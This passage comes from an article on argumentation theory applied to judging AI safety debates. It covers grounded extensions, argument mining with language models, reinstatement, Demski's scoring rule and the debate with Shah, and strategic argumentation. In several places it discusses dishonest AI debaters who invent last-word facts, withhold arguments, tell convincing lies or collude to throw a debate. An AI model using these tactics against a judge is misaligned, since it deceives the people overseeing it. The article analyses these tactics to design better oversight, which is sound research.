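Nothing defeats 4 or 6, so *F*(∅) = {4, 6}. This set defends 2, because 2's only defeater is 3, which 4 defeats. Logicians call 2's recovery "reinstatement". The set does not defend 1, because although 6 deals with the signature, neither 4 nor 6 defeats 2, which also defeats 1. The second application therefore gives {2, 4, 6}. A third adds nothing, since 2 defeats 1, 4 defeats 3, 6 defeats 5, and nothing in the set defeats 2, 4 or 6, so {2, 4, 6} is the grounded extension.

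Alice's argument for a late date and Bob's argument for 1652 have both failed. Dung's theory allows this result, but the judge of a debate has to pick a winner.

The grounded extension also leaves ties unresolved. Prakken gives the standard example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not, the arguments that Nixon was and was not a pacifist defeat each other, and the grounded extension contains neither. This can be more cautious than a judge would want. Suppose two expert witnesses contradict each other, and either one's testimony would defeat a third argument. The third argument loses whichever witness is right, yet its status is undecided under the grounded extension. Other methods in Dung's theory reject the third argument because it fails however the tie is broken.

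### The smallest change that reverses the result

These definitions let us define "decisive point" exactly. Let *m* be the argument for the main claim and let *G*(*A*) be the grounded extension of the arguments in *A*. A decisive set is a smallest set *R* of other arguments that would change whether *m* is accepted if the judge threw them out, meaning that *m* belongs to exactly one of *G*(*A*) and *G*(*A* \ *R*). Applying this definition to AI debate is an inference, not an established method.

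In the painting debate, Alice's argument 1 stands if we throw out 2, because the only other argument that defeats 1 is 5, and 6 defeats 5. Argument 1 also stands if we throw out 4, because 3 can then defeat 2. So {2} and {4} are both decisive sets. Throwing out 3, 5 or 6 does not make argument 1 stand. Bob's argument for 1652 has a different decisive set, {6}. If the signature is not on top of the varnish, argument 5 stands, because 2 still defeats 1.

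The judge should therefore find out whether the second invoice exists and whether the signature lies on top of the varnish. Whether pigments are better evidence than signatures makes no difference in this transcript, because both arguments have been undercut.

Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, define this test for a single argument. Argument A is *necessary* for the rejection of argument B if A attacks or defends B, directly or through a chain, and B would be accepted without A. They also prove that if B is rejected but no argument is necessary for its rejection, then B has at least two direct attackers. Their aim was to explain the results of argumentation systems, not to help judges of AI debates.

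Alice's argument would be in this position if she had never made argument 6. Rejecting 2 or 4 would then leave her argument tied with 5, and rejecting 5 would leave it defeated by 2. The decisive sets would be {2, 5} and {4, 5}, so to uphold Alice's argument, the judge would have to reject both Bob's argument about the signature and one of his arguments about the restorer. If the debate narrowed to only one of these disputes, Alice could win it and still not establish her answer.

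For arguments that are accepted, Borg and Bex use a different test. Consider every set of arguments that contains the accepted one, has no internal conflict and defends all its members. A supporting argument is necessary if it appears in all of these sets. This test can give a different result from the removal test, which throws an argument out and checks whether the accepted one survives. Suppose two arguments each defeat the same objection to Alice's main argument, and the first also defeats the second. The first is necessary by Borg and Bex's definition, because the second can't stand against it. But if the judge removed the first, the second would defeat the objection, and Alice's main argument would survive. A judge who wants to know whether an error in the first argument would change the result should use the removal test.

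One can also ask which arguments are enough to keep the main one acceptable, whatever happens to the rest. Ulbricht and Wallner, in *Strong Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, call a set of arguments with this property a strong explanation. Their example is a discussion in 2020 about moving a conference online:

- *e*: The conference should be online, to avoid spreading disease.
- *d*: An online meeting is not the same experience.
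- *c*: That is normally a good point, but not in 2020.
- *b*: Both of you are wrong, because all this flying harms the environment.
- *a*: Our community is too small to have much effect on the climate.

Each argument attacks the one before it, and *b* also attacks *d*. The usual defence of *e* consists of *a*, *c* and *e*, but *c* and *e* are enough. If *a* fails, *b* defeats *c*, but it also defeats *d*, the only argument attacking *e*. A reader can therefore accept the online conference without deciding who is right about the climate, which would be valuable to a judge with little time. However, strong explanations are computationally harder to work with than ordinary defences, and even a minimal one can contain arguments that attack each other, because different members may be needed in different cases.

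So far the removal test has treated arguments as separate items. In a transcript, several arguments may share a premise, and if that premise is false, they all fail. Ulbricht and Wallner's *Strongly Accepting Subframeworks* extends their approach from abstract graphs to arguments with internal structure.

Prakken's *Modelling Support Relations between Arguments in Debates* gives another reason to look inside the arguments. In one example, John says that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. Mary supports him by saying that Nixon regularly attended a Quaker church, and Bob replies that Nixon went only to please his wife. Prakken leaves it to the person evaluating the debate to decide whether John's argument falls with Mary's. If they would have accepted that Nixon was a Quaker without Mary's help, Bob's reply doesn't affect John's argument. Otherwise, it removes the support for John's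 argument too. So an objection can be decisive for one judge and irrelevant to another, depending on what each already believes.

### Turning prose into a graph

All of this assumes that someone has converted the transcript into arguments and attacks. Prakken makes the same assumption and calls the conversion "far from trivial". Researchers in a field called argument mining now use language models for it.

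Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, split argument mining into stages because models often lose track of the overall structure when they do it in one pass. Their system finds the statements that play a part in the argument, identifies the main conclusion, and works backwards to the premises for each conclusion in turn. Optional stages separate premises that work only together from premises that support a conclusion independently, look for unstated premises, and distinguish undercuts from other attacks.

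These optional stages matter most for the tests above. Premises that work only together belong to one minimal argument, so refuting one of them is enough to defeat it, while independent premises form separate arguments. In an example about a college that passes every student to protect its tuition income, the system added the unstated premise that the teacher must do what the board demands. A judge might well want to question that premise. Pirozelli and colleagues report that the system recovers arguments adequately but warn that it can also add trivial premises, which someone must then filter out.

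*Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to tell whether one argument attacks or supports another. People with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments from European Parliament debates as support, attack or neither. Two people labelled each pair, and they agreed 76.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the final labels on 74% of pairs, while a much smaller model that other researchers had trained specifically for such tasks matched 21%. Models newer than Sonnet 4.5 may do better, but the experts' disagreement suggests that many pairs have no clearly correct label.

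Errors of this size would be a serious problem for finding a decisive point. Six arguments form 15 pairs. If a model labelled each pair correctly 74% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole graph right only about 1% of the time (0.74¹⁵ ≈ 0.011). Many errors would not affect the main claim, and an AI debate could make the task easier by requiring debaters to state which earlier argument they are attacking. But in the painting debate, if the model missed only argument 4's attack on argument 3, Alice's argument would be accepted instead of rejected.

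Summarising a debate can distort it more than mislabelling a pair of arguments. Cunningham and colleagues had two Claude models summarise debates and compared the balance of support and attack before and after. In the full debate on one proposal, to continue a programme of better regulation, the arguments gave the proposal a strength of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly below neutral. In the summary by the smaller model, Claude Haiku, its strength rose to 0.89 because the summary kept three supporting arguments and only one attack. Across the two debates, the summaries kept the direction of the balance for only 19% to 53% of the proposals. These were debates between politicians, but the result is a reason to be cautious about giving the judge of an AI debate a summary instead of the transcript, since the summary could omit the decisive attack.

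Cunningham and colleagues also found that a strict division into accepted and rejected arguments told them little. None of the proposals belonged to any of the sets that their version of Dung's theory accepts, so it could not distinguish popular proposals from contested ones. They recommend graded strengths. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, use such strengths in a system for analysing political debates. They illustrate it with the claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions, with an initial strength of 0.7. An attack based on costs has strength 0.6, and a supporting argument about investing the revenue has strength 0.8. The calculation starts with support minus attack:

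*α* = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2

*E* = *α*² / (1 + *α*²) ≈ 0.038

final strength = *E* + (1 − *E*) × 0.7 ≈ 0.712

If the balance *α* is negative, the final strength is (1 − *E*) × 0.7 instead. The formula gives about 0.82 without the attack and about 0.51 without the support. If the judge accepts claims with a strength above 0.5, removing either argument leaves the verdict the same, so neither is decisive. Graded strengths suit conclusions that rest on accumulated evidence, but they make it less likely that a single point will decide a dispute. *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) offers a partial substitute. When new material changes which of two claims is stronger, its method traces the change to particular arguments.

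Alfano and colleagues base the arguments' initial strengths partly on the probabilities that the language model assigned to its own output while extracting the arguments. These probabilities reflect the model's confidence in the extraction and its estimate of what is plausible in context. A judge who relied on them in an AI debate would be leaving much of the judgement to a third AI system.

### The dispute over relevance

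Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model of AI debaters who play to win. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, they wrote that the literature on frameworks like Dung's "seems less relevant" to their work because it focuses on non-monotonic reasoning, which they describe as reasoning in which claims can be retracted. It also takes the language and structure of the arguments as given, while they wanted to study how arguments relate to an underlying world. But they thought Prakken's earlier work on persuasion dialogues was well suited to tracking the debaters' commitments.

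Prakken, Cunningham and colleagues, and Alfano and colleagues all apply argumentation frameworks to debates between people. Prakken has in mind someone who has read a finished debate and wants to know which of its claims to accept, much as the judge of an AI debate does in some ways. But this person is free to add their own arguments and to rank the ones they have read, while the judge of an AI debate may know too little to do either.

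The first reason seems weaker. In Dung's framework, nobody has to retract anything. Alice's argument about the pigment stays in the table, and Bob's replies change only whether a reader should accept it. Replies in an AI debate can have the same effect.

The second reason is much harder to answer. Argument 4 belongs to the grounded extension because nothing in the transcript defeats it, whether or not the restorer sent a second invoice. If Bob invented the invoice in the debate's last statement, Alice could not reply, and a judge who trusted the grounded extension would accept the lie. The graph can point the judge to the invoice, but someone still has to check whether it exists.

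## Non-monotonic reasoning: when a later statement reverses the verdict

A mathematician who has checked a step of a proof correctly never has to check it again. If the premises Γ entail a conclusion α, they still entail it after someone adds further premises Δ:

if Γ ⊢ α, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ α.

Logicians call this kind of reasoning "monotonic" because adding premises never removes a conclusion. The proofs about debate rely on it. In the prime-counting debate, for example, once the judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, nothing Alice adds can make 9 prime.

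Everyday reasoning is non-monotonic. Modgil explains in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* that people withdraw a conclusion when new information conflicts with it or with an assumption behind it. Caminada, Dvořák and Vesic give an example in *Preferred Semantics as Socratic Discussion*. Sjaak probably went to the football game, since he is a fan and people say his car was parked near the stadium. Then his friends say he watched the game with them in a bar. Sjaak is still a fan and his car may still have been near the stadium, but the conclusion no longer looks safe.

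As with the repainted sky in the painting debate, the judge needs to know both whether every statement is true and whether some further fact would cancel the inference. In an AI debate, one of the debaters usually has to supply that fact.

### Alaska or Bali

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where the judge should go on vacation. They did not use an argumentation framework, but the debate fits easily into one. Each statement defeats the one before it, and the third column gives the grounded extension (the most cautious set of acceptable arguments) after each statement.

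| No. | Statement | Acceptable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice: Alaska. | 1 | Alaska |
| 2 | Bob: Bali. | 2 | Bali |
| 3 | Alice: Your passport won't arrive in time for Bali. | 1, 3 | Alaska |
| 4 | Bob: Expedited passport service takes only two weeks. | 2, 4 | Bali |

Statement 2 defeats statement 1 because Bali sounds warmer and the judge prefers it. Statement 3 defeats statement 2, the only objection to Alaska, so Alaska becomes acceptable again. This is called reinstatement. Statement 4 then reinstates Bali by defeating statement 3. Later experiments test whether people respond to reinstatement as the theory predicts.

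Each statement reverses the verdict. In a single chain like this one, the last argument is always acceptable, and so is every second argument before it. If each statement convinces the judge, whoever spoke last wins. There is no obvious reason for the chain to end at statement 4. If the flight left in ten days, Alice could say so, and Alaska would win again.

The chain also leaves out most of what matters about vacations. Irving and colleagues list some of it: Bali has nicer beaches, Alaska is pleasant in summer, it is now February, and Hawaii is both warm and in the United States. Hawaii may well be the best answer, but if Alice switches to it at statement 3, Bob should win, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. This rule is meant to train debaters to open with their best answer, since Bob can name something better if Alice opens with anything else. A verdict for Bali means only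 that Bali beat Alaska, unless the judge has reason to think that Bob would have named Hawaii if it were better.

### When the debate should stop

The judge may feel sure that Bali is right after statement 2, having forgotten about the passport, and just as sure about Alaska after statement 3, having never heard of expedited service. Irving and colleagues therefore have the debate end when a debater no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind and resigns, rather than when the judge feels confident.

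This rule leaves the decision to the people or systems who know most about the remaining objections. But real debates have a length limit, and if a debate reaches it before those objections run out, the final statement wins by default. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater should be able to win by showing that the question can't be settled in the available space. In a board game that might last more than 100 moves, for example, Alice could claim that 100 moves won't decide it, then play to delay the result while Bob plays to finish. If Bob fails to win in time, Alice has supported her claim. The judge must not accept such claims too easily, or every debate would end with one.

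They also propose testing whether debates are long enough by asking the judge for an opinion after each of several statements. If the opinion still switches between sides at the end, debate is not working for that question. The vacation debate would fail this test if it were cut off after statement 4. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a judge's opinion also settles if the honest debater can't find the flaw in a lie or if the judge has stopped paying attention.

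Experiments suggest that speaking order matters. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits and six pixels, an honest debater facing a liar that could change its story won 81.5% of games when it moved second and therefore last, but 67.4% when it moved first. When the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the gap shrank to three points (90.4% against 87.4%). *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also reports a significant bias towards the second debater when language models argued in turn. Irving and colleagues suggest having both debaters speak at once, or holding each debate twice with the order swapped, which doubles the judge's reading.

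### The same rule as a formal game

Logicians have built games in which an argument wins by the same standard. A proponent puts forward an argument, an opponent attacks it, the proponent attacks the attack, and so on. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (Jha, Belardinelli and Toni, 2019) describes a version in which a line of play ends when it reaches an argument that nothing attacks. The proponent has a "grounded winning strategy" if they can answer every attack the opponent could make and every resulting line of play ends. An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when its proponent has such a strategy.

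If the four vacation statements are the only arguments, Bob wins whether he is the proponent of Bali or Alice is the proponent of Alaska, regardless of the judge's confidence. In the first case, Alice can attack only with the passport argument, Bob replies with the expedited service, and Alice has no answer. In the second, Bob attacks with Bali, Alice replies with the passport argument, Bob replies with the expedited service, and Alice again has no answer.

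The requirement that every line end rules out arguing in circles. Caminada and colleagues consider two arguments, A and B, that attack each other. The proponent of A can answer B only by repeating A, and this exchange could go on forever, so the opponent never has to give in. Caminada and Podlaszewski's *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* describes the standard as persuading an opponent who is as sceptical as possible.

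In the usual version of this game, winning once is not enough to establish an argument. Suppose Alice can answer one objection to her argument but not another. If her opponent raises the one she can answer, she wins, though a better opponent would have beaten her. Caminada and colleagues find it odd that one win is not enough, since whether you persuade someone should depend on the discussion you had. The judge of an AI debate also sees only one discussion, and so depends on the losing debater having chosen their best objection.

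Modgil describes more realistic dialogues, in which the arguments are not all known in advance. Participants build them from what they believe and what others have said, and can go back and attack earlier statements. If they make every allowable argument that the public statements support, the game gives the same result as the logic. Meeting that condition makes the dialogue far more thorough than an AI debate, and far longer. In Modgil's dialogues, asking why a claim is true counts as an attack until someone gives a reason. If Alice asked Bob how he knew that expedited service takes two weeks and he had no answer, the judge would discount his statement without needing to know anything about passports.

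### Defeaters all the way down

The stopping rule relies on the losing debater to resign. But in a zero-sum game, a debater who has run out of honest replies gains nothing by resigning, and may prefer to say something false in the hope that the debate ends there. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski (2020) proposed a scoring rule to discourage this, as part of an argument that debate could correct the mistakes of an easily fooled judge.

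The argument starts from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, that for any terrible outcome there is some way to explain to people why it is terrible. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater. An AI system trained only to produce defeaters would soon learn to produce convincing false ones against good proposals too. So Demski also assumes that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own, and so on at every level. If debaters can find these defeaters, they can always refute a dishonest argument.

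In Demski's game, the judge scores each statement as it comes, assuming nobody will refute it. A debater who seems to have decisively defeated the previous statement gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing scores 0. The debate may end at random after each turn.

In Demski's example, a person finds a $100 bill. One AI system advises buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and recommends buying donuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the first system's score is −2 and the second's is +1. The first system replies that the person's friend Sally would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This convinces the judge too, and the second system concedes. Both finish on −1, so the second system would have done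 better to concede at once and score 0.

The penalty has to be larger than the reward because of the last-word problem. Suppose a debater has only a false but convincing reply left, and let *r* be the probability that the debate continues and the opponent refutes it. If we ignore later turns, the average score from lying is

1 − *r* with a penalty of 1 point,

1 − 2*r* with a penalty of 2 points.

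With the smaller penalty, lying beats conceding unless refutation is certain. With the larger one, lying pays only if *r* is below one half.

The same arithmetic also applies to honest objections. If the opponent is more likely than not to get away with a false reply, an honest debater scores better by conceding to a lie than by exposing it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed this out in the comments on the proposal, and Demski agreed that it was a serious problem.

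### Weak and strong factored cognition

Shah's main reply was about the argument's foundations. Demski wanted a case for debate that did not depend on *factored cognition*, the idea that people can settle hard questions by combining the answers to easier ones. Shah separated two versions of it:

- **Strong:** for any question, a person can either answer it directly or break it into subquestions and combine their answers correctly.
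- **Weak:** for any question with a correct answer, there is a tree of subquestions that supports the answer. A person can check each answer at the bottom of the tree, and can check every other answer if told the correct answers beneath it. The person never approves a wrong answer on the basis of correct subanswers.

Under the weak version, only the debaters need to know how to break up the question. This version also gives the honest debater a winning strategy if the tree is finite and the debate can be as long as necessary. As in the prime-counting debate, the opponent has to dispute one of the subanswers at each stage, until the debate reaches something the judge can check. If debates have a maximum length, the tree must fit within it, and Shah doubted that every question has such a tree.

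Shah argued that Demski's assumptions imply the weak version. One can build the tree by stating the best objection to an answer, then the best reply to that objection, then the best objection to the reply, until no objection remains. The judge can check whether each statement defeats the one before it, but has to trust that the debaters raised the best available objection each time.

Demski answered that having no bad arguments is not the same as having a good one. Suppose Plato ate fish two days before he met Socrates, and no trace of the meal survives. "Fish" is the correct answer to what he ate that day, but no tree of arguments could support it. Shah replied that we should want an AI system to answer that nobody can know, and that an opponent who disagreed could be challenged to do better.

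Demski and Shah also had different debate rules in mind. Demski imagined an honest debater who proves that 2 + 2 = 4 from 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The opponent disputes none of these sums but argues that 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If asked to defend 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent can say that 2 + 4 = 7, and so on without end. Each claim follows from the next, and the judge never reaches a final one. Shah had assumed that a debater must dispute something specific in the other's argument, which would force the opponent to reject one of the three easy sums. Where the rules allow counterarguments instead, Shah suggested exploring both sides' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

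By the end, Demski and Shah had each given up a central claim. Demski conceded that the scoring rule helps only under "pretty weird assumptions under which debate looks pretty doomed overall", and Shah accepted that Demski's assumptions do not seem to imply weak factored cognition after all.

A clearer statement of the requirements survived. Any such argument must assume that every bad argument has a convincing refutation and that some good arguments have none. If a clever enough debater can find a convincing reply to anything, the judge sees the same pattern of claim and refutation whether or not the debaters are honest. Shah argued that no scoring rule based on the judge's opinions could then make honesty the only stable strategy. Demski thought it safer to assume that convincing lies always exist but are harder to find than honest refutations. That might hold during training but fail as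 the debaters improve, and Demski acknowledged that it would be difficult to become confident of it.

Another commenter noticed that Demski assumes a flaw can be described to the judge, but not that the judge can see that the description fits the argument. A judge who knows what circular reasoning is may still be unable to tell whether a particular argument is circular.

### Many weak pieces of evidence

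A single refutation can defeat any of the arguments discussed so far. For conclusions that rest on accumulated evidence, Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to state their confidence in each point and to attack any overstatement.

Suppose the judge thinks at the outset that the odds on a claim are 1 to 100. Alice offers five independent pieces of evidence. Each really doubles the odds, which brings them to 32 to 100, a probability of 24%. But Alice says that each piece triples the odds, which would bring them to 243 to 100, or 71%. Bob can correct her:

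| Pieces corrected | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 243 to 100 | 71% |
| 1 | 162 to 100 | 62% |
| 2 | 108 to 100 | 52% |
| 3 | 72 to 100 | 42% |

No single correction brings the claim below 50%, so no one point is decisive, and Bob has to win three separate disputes. If a debater loses for any proven overstatement, Bob needs to prove only one, and the judge reaches the right verdict.

The same rule can also give the wrong verdict. If four of Alice's pieces of evidence each multiplied the odds by ten and she overstated only the fifth, the claim would be 99.5% likely with the correct figure, but she would still lose. A judge could avoid this mistake by recalculating the odds instead of punishing the overstatement, but would have to understand how the evidence combines. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater may be unable to convince a judge that an unfamiliar method of reasoning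 is sound. Even experts find it hard to tell whether a piece of evidence doubles the odds or triples them.

Sometimes one objection does defeat many pieces of evidence together. If Alice's five pieces were newspaper stories and Bob showed that all five came from the same press release, she would have only one piece of evidence. Each story could be accurate and her confidence in each could be reasonable. Her error would be counting them separately, so a judge should check where accumulated evidence came from before considering how strong each piece is.

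Li and colleagues handle accumulated evidence without any single decisive point. In their example, the judge will believe a claim if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, no more than half really do, so she has mislabelled at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, and his chance of picking a bad one is at least

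(1/6) ÷ (2/3) = 1/4.

Eleven independent picks would have a more than 95% chance of catching Alice. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mislabelled paper could reverse the majority, and Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. Under the protocol, Alice loses if Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues defend this rule by saying that we should distrust any argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements and would collapse if one of them were wrong.

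The drawback is that the debate must be repeated many times. If each paper's support rests on a similar vote about further claims, and each of those on another, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim in one debate falls to 1/64, and he needs about 191 debates for 95% confidence. That is still far fewer than the nearly one million claims in such a tree if every vote has 99 members. But suppose Alice is honest and the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, independently each time. If one rejection in the 191 debates is enough to convict her, she would lose about 85% of the time. Like the earlier proofs, the protocol makes no allowance for the judge's errors.

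Even an unbiased judge needs enough of the evidence to reach the right verdict. In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters reveal one fact per turn. A debate with as many rounds as there are relevant facts leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal them all. With fewer rounds, the debate may not reach the truth. Suppose the question is whether an even number of 20 fair coins landed heads. A judge who has seen 19 of the coins knows no more about the answer than one who has seen none.

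### An objection that nobody raised

In the game with the photograph of a cat, the two debaters, Alice and Bob, may each reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can win by revealing that pixel. If he doesn't, Irving and colleagues treat this as an admission that she is telling the truth.

How much a judge should infer depends on how often Bob would object to false claims and to true ones. Suppose one in five of Alice's claims is false, and Bob objects to 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. After he lets a claim pass, the chance that it is false is

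(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 3%.

If flaws are so hard to find that Bob objects to only 30% of false claims, the chance is about 16%, only slightly below the 20% the judge started with.

The rules of the debate affect these rates. Bob needs to refute only one of Alice's points, so he may ignore nine others, even false ones, to concentrate on the weakest. His silence about those nine is much weaker evidence than his silence about the pixel. An explicit concession is stronger evidence than silence, so a judge who can ask questions should ask for one. Under Demski's scoring, Bob may also stay silent about a real flaw because he expects Alice to get away with a false reply.

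The kind of claim also matters. In the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski distinguished claims an opponent could refute in one step from claims that would take a long debate to refute. If Alice proposes a delivery route and states its length, Bob can point to a single wrong distance, so his silence should reassure the judge. If she reports the result of an enormous calculation, Bob would have to trace the error through many levels, and the judge would have to trust that both debaters would have argued well throughout.

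A debater's silence is evidence only if the debater had a chance to reply. If Alice resigned after hearing about the expedited passport service, the judge has some reason to believe she knew of no answer to it. If the debate ended because it reached its limit of four statements, the judge has only Bob's word to rely on, even though the transcript is the same in both cases.

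## Strategic argument: formal models of debaters who play to win

Dung's framework takes the arguments in a dispute as given and determines which can be accepted. But debaters who want to win choose which arguments to present. They may keep quiet about an objection to their own case, or hold back a good argument because it would help the other side. Researchers in strategic argumentation study these choices as games.

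### A game with private arguments

Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, describes the basic game. Alice wants a disputed argument to be accepted, and Bob wants to prevent that. Each has a stock of arguments that the other can't see. They take turns adding one or more of these to a shared pool, and each turn must end with the result that player wants. In the version that uses the grounded extension (the most cautious set of acceptable arguments), the disputed argument must be in that set after each of Alice's turns and outside it after each of Bob's. A player who can't achieve this loses.

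The arguments below are an invention, but they attack one another in the same pattern as in one of Maher's examples.

| | Argument | Held by | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The bridge is safe, because it passed an inspection in May. | Alice | |
| B | The inspector did not test the cables. | Bob | A |
| C | The inspector's log records a cable test. | Alice | B |
| D | The log file carries a date a week before the inspection, so it can't be a record of it. | Bob | C |
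| E | The computer's clock was a week slow, so the file's date proves nothing. | Bob | D |

Alice plays A, Bob plays B, Alice plays C and Bob plays D. Alice has nothing left to play and loses. If Bob instead plays B and E together on his first turn, Alice again replies with C. D is now useless to Bob because E defeats it, so Alice wins.

If all five arguments were presented, the grounded extension would be {A, C, E}, and the bridge would count as safe. Bob wins only by withholding E. Maher would call this "honest" play, because in that paper the word means only trying to win without cheating. A judge who reads the finished transcript and checks the log file will find that Bob reported the date correctly.

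Whether this could happen in an AI debate depends on what Alice knows. If the debaters are two copies of one model with the same documents, she probably knows about the clock too and can play E herself. If they have different information, she may not.

### When hiding an argument pays

Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which people do best by revealing what they know. Rahwan and Larson (2008) applied it to Dung's framework in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*. In their setting, all players reveal their arguments at once, and the rule accepts the grounded extension. They call a rule "strategy-proof" if revealing everything is each player's best choice whatever the others do.

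Their first results were for players who want as many of their own arguments accepted as possible. In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé studied the more familiar case of a player who cares about a single "focal" argument. They showed that this player gains nothing by hiding arguments if none of the player's own arguments works against the focal one, directly or indirectly. An argument works against the focal one if some path of attacks from it to the focal argument contains an odd number of attacks.

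Bob's focal argument is B. E attacks D, D attacks C, and C attacks B. This chain of three attacks makes E work against B, so Bob may gain by hiding E. Rahwan and colleagues use the same chain of four arguments, divided among three players, to show that hiding an argument can help a player. They also show that hiding doesn't always help when such a chain exists. For example, if Bob could prove that the inspector had made up the log, that alone would defeat C, and mentioning the clock wouldn't hurt him.

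This result assumes that somebody catches players who invent arguments and throws them out of the game. If players can lie, the condition also requires that no argument the player lacks defends the focal one, directly or indirectly. An AI debate would rarely satisfy that requirement, because some false statement would nearly always answer an objection if the judge believed it.

The first part would often fail for honest debaters too. Someone who defends the correct answer to a complicated question usually knows of some evidence against it, so a judge can't tell which debater is lying just by discovering that one of them withheld something.

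### Easy to check, hard to choose

An argument can also give the other side material for a rebuttal. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2013) gives an example from a criminal trial. The prosecution has found the accused's ID card near the scene of a murder, and the accused says somebody had stolen it. Later the accused claims to have been at "facility A" at the time of the murder. But nobody can enter facility A without an ID card, so the alibi lets the prosecution refute the theft story.

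In this version of the game, the players share some facts and hold private rules of the form "if *a*, then usually *b*", written *a* ⇒ *b*. When two rules of equal strength lead to opposite conclusions, neither conclusion follows. In both games below, the facts are *a*, *d* and *f*, and the first player wants to establish *b*.

| First player's rules | Opponent's rules | What the first player should play |
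|---|---|---|
| *a* ⇒ *b*, *d* ⇒ *c*, *c* ⇒ *b* | *c* ⇒ *e*, (*e* and *f*) ⇒ not *b* | Only *a* ⇒ *b* |
| *a* ⇒ *b*, *d* ⇒ not *c* | *f* ⇒ *c*, (*c* and *d*) ⇒ not *b* | Both rules |

In the top row, *a* ⇒ *b* is enough. If the first player adds the other route to *b*, the opponent can use *c* to get *e*, then combine *e* with *f* to get "not *b*", which blocks the conclusion. In the bottom row, *a* ⇒ *b* alone fails, because the opponent can get *c* from *f* and then "not *b*" from *c* and *d*. The first player can prevent this by also playing *d* ⇒ not *c*, because *c* and "not *c*" then cancel out. So a player can't rely on saying as little as possible, or on saying everything.

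Once the players have played their rules, a computer can work out what follows from them in time proportional to the rules' total size. Choosing which rules to play is much harder. A player with 30 private rules has more than a billion possible sets to choose from. Governatori and colleagues proved that this choice is NP-complete, which means that a computer can check a proposed set quickly, but a fast method for always finding a successful set would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no such method exists.

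Their proof starts from a different problem, which two of them had studied earlier. An agent has beliefs, intentions and obligations. Suppose it intends both *p* and *s*, believes that together they bring about *q*, and has an obligation to avoid *q*. In this logic, the belief and the intentions together cancel that obligation. The problem is to decide whether the agent can restore it by giving up some of its intentions, without losing any other obligation. In this example it can, by giving up *p*, but the general problem is NP-complete.

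Governatori and colleagues translate each intention into a rule that a player can play or withhold, and the beliefs and obligations into the game's other facts and rules. Choosing which intentions to keep then becomes choosing which rules to play. The translation makes the problem larger by at most a constant factor, so a fast method for choosing arguments would also quickly solve the older problem of choosing intentions.

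This result only partly helps a judge. Once somebody has written the arguments as rules, it's easy to work out who is ahead, and a dishonest debater may fail to find a winning set of arguments. But the proof doesn't show that the search is any easier for an honest debater, who may also fail and lose despite having both the correct answer and the arguments to support it.

The result also concerns the hardest cases as the number of rules grows. A player with ten private rules has only 1,024 sets to try, which a computer can do almost instantly. But a successful move only puts a player ahead for one turn. Maher considers a player who has secretly learned all the opponent's arguments and wants a strategy that wins against every reply. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

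Other debate rules can spare the honest debater this search. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob draws one of Alice's sub-claims at random, and he can find the right probabilities efficiently by solving a linear program. Honest play is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. However, the debaters have to repeat the debate many times, and Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

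### Collusion, espionage and audits

Maher studies two ways of cheating. In espionage, one player secretly learns the other's private arguments. In collusion, the players agree in advance who will win. If Bob had agreed to lose the bridge debate, he could play B and E together. The rules of the basic game allow this because they require only that players keep going while they have a move.

To catch Bob, an auditor needs a stricter standard, but one that never forces a player who is trying to win into a worse move. Maher proposes that every move be minimal, meaning that the player couldn't drop any part of it and still be ahead. B and E together fail this test because B was enough. Maher proves that for every move that isn't minimal, there is a minimal one at least as good for the player, so the standard never forces a worse move.

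Requiring players to use the *fewest* arguments would be a mistake. In another of Maher's examples, a player has to defeat two arguments and can use either one argument that defeats both or two that defeat one each. Both moves are minimal, but the opponent can answer the single argument and not the pair.

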